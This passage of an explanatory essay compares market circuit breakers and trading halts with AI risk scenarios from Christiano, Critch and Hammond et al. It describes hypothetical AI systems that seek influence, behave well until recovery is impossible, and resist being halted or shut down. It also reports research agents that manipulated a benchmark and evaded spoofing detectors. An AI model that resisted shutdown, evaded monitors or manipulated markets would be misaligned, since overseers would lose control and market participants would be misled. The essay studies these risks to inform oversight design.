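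In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tells a longer story of that kind, in which society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes. For a while people correct the results with ad hoc restrictions. Then the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to reason about, and the corrections themselves depend on automated trial and error. Some systems may also come to seek influence for its own sake, behaving well only until a crisis makes recovery impossible.

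The halts support this story in some ways. Regulators mostly added these ad hoc restrictions after something had gone wrong, and the halts are automated because people are too slow. The firms' own limits took effect together on 6 May 2010, which was a small example of what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure.

The controls have stayed simple for almost four decades. Anyone with a list of recent trades can calculate a price band by hand, and the overnight bands of 2026 are simpler than the daytime ones. The rule that stops the trading programs uses only a price, even though the programs themselves may be impossible for an outsider to understand. Equally simple controls in other fields would require a measure of the harm in question that is as simple as a price.

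Christiano makes another point relevant to the slow repairs. People may not agree to expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning, and if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one to warn them. The stock market had warnings in 1987, 2010, 2012 and 2015, and most of the reforms followed them. That record is an encouraging sign that people respond to warnings, but it gives little reassurance about a failure that comes without one.

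In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Christiano gave two reasons why people might eventually be unable to take work back from a vast number of AI systems. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop them. The second reason doesn't apply to trading programs, which cannot stop a regulator, but the first already applies in part. An exchange can do without the programs for 15 minutes or the rest of a day. To do without them for a year, it would need people to quote prices for thousands of stocks, and few of the specialists who once did so are left.

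Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, emphasizes competition rather than any one system. He compares the competitive process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the distracted one catches up. In his main story, companies that automate their management outcompete those that do not, until a network of automated companies trades mostly with itself. Countries that regulate the network strictly fall behind and loosen their rules. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the network is too well defended and too closely tied to their basic needs to shut down. Critch concludes that switching off one system or company is not enough, and that people have to change how the systems interact.

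By that test, a kill switch differs greatly from a market-wide halt, because it affects one firm while the halt changes conditions for everyone at once, which is the kind of measure Critch asks for. Competitive pressure is also visible, for example in the move to 23-hour trading with lighter protection at night, but so far regulators have still been able to impose common rules within one country. Crypto trading, which is spread over many exchanges with no common halt, looks more like what Critch describes.

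Critch also describes two countries whose warning systems start a war by mistake. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people decide to retaliate because a faulty system gives them false information. Citigroup's trader was in a similar but far less dangerous position, because a missing price caused a field to display the expected figure of 58 million. Putting a person in the loop helps only if that person can see accurate information that the machine's error has not affected.

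Critch also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tightly coupled systems, in which one failure passes quickly to the next part. He observes that people often patch such systems by coupling them more tightly. The price bands fit this pattern because they tie every exchange to one processor, although the trading pauses they trigger loosen the coupling by putting five minutes between one event and the next.

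### Trading programs that learn

Most of the programs in this history followed fixed instructions. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, consider what may happen when programs adapt to one another. They describe the Flash Crash as a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its input, and think its speed set it apart. They expect more such episodes wherever fast agents multiply, because competition rewards agents that act faster than their human overseers.

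They also worry that if a handful of AI models make the decisions for many firms that look independent, those firms may all sell at once. Suppose ten market makers each have a one in five chance of withdrawing during a sudden fall. If they decide independently, all ten withdraw in about one fall in 10 million. If all ten rely on one model that reacts the same way for each of them, they all withdraw in one fall in five. Real firms would be somewhere in between, as they were on 6 May 2010, when separate programs reacted to the same drop in the index.

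A pause works by bringing in buyers who see things differently. If most funds based their views on the same model, five more minutes would bring few new bids, however well the auction worked.

Learning programs may also discover tactics that nobody taught them. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Shearer and others in which an agent, trained only to maximise its profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled others about market conditions. Wang and Wellman found that spoofing could be adapted to evade better and better detectors, though the disguise made it less effective. Both experiments were done in research settings, and neither tested a trading halt. A learning agent might sell early when a halt was likely, or push a share to the edge of its price band if that was profitable. People have already been convicted of spoofing by hand, so the motive is familiar.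 *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests that AI agents could also set off instability deliberately, which the algorithms of 2010 did not do.

Hammond and colleagues propose remedies drawn partly from market rules: enforced pauses when a system's behaviour passes a threshold, a return to earlier strategies, and limits on how often agents may update or how many may interact. They cite the Flash Crash as a case where a halt was used, although that halt covered only futures and lasted five seconds. In the share market, going back to earlier software helped in 2024 but made things worse at Knight, which suggests returning to an earlier version only when someone knows it was safe.

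Practitioners share some of these concerns. IT Brew (2025) asked people in finance and technology about the chance of another flash crash, and said AI will test the circuit breakers because it can also trade at high frequency. Wellman told the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, that he hoped regulators could learn from today's autonomous agents how to regulate far more capable ones.

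These lessons are hard to apply to the AI systems in Christiano's and Critch's stories, which have reasons to resist a halt and act through thousands of companies, with no single point where anyone could stop them. None of the trading programs in these events tried to prevent a halt, and it was human traders who chose to evade the New York sidecar. The programs also needed an exchange or another regulated venue to complete each trade, so a handful of institutions could stop all of them by refusing to match orders.
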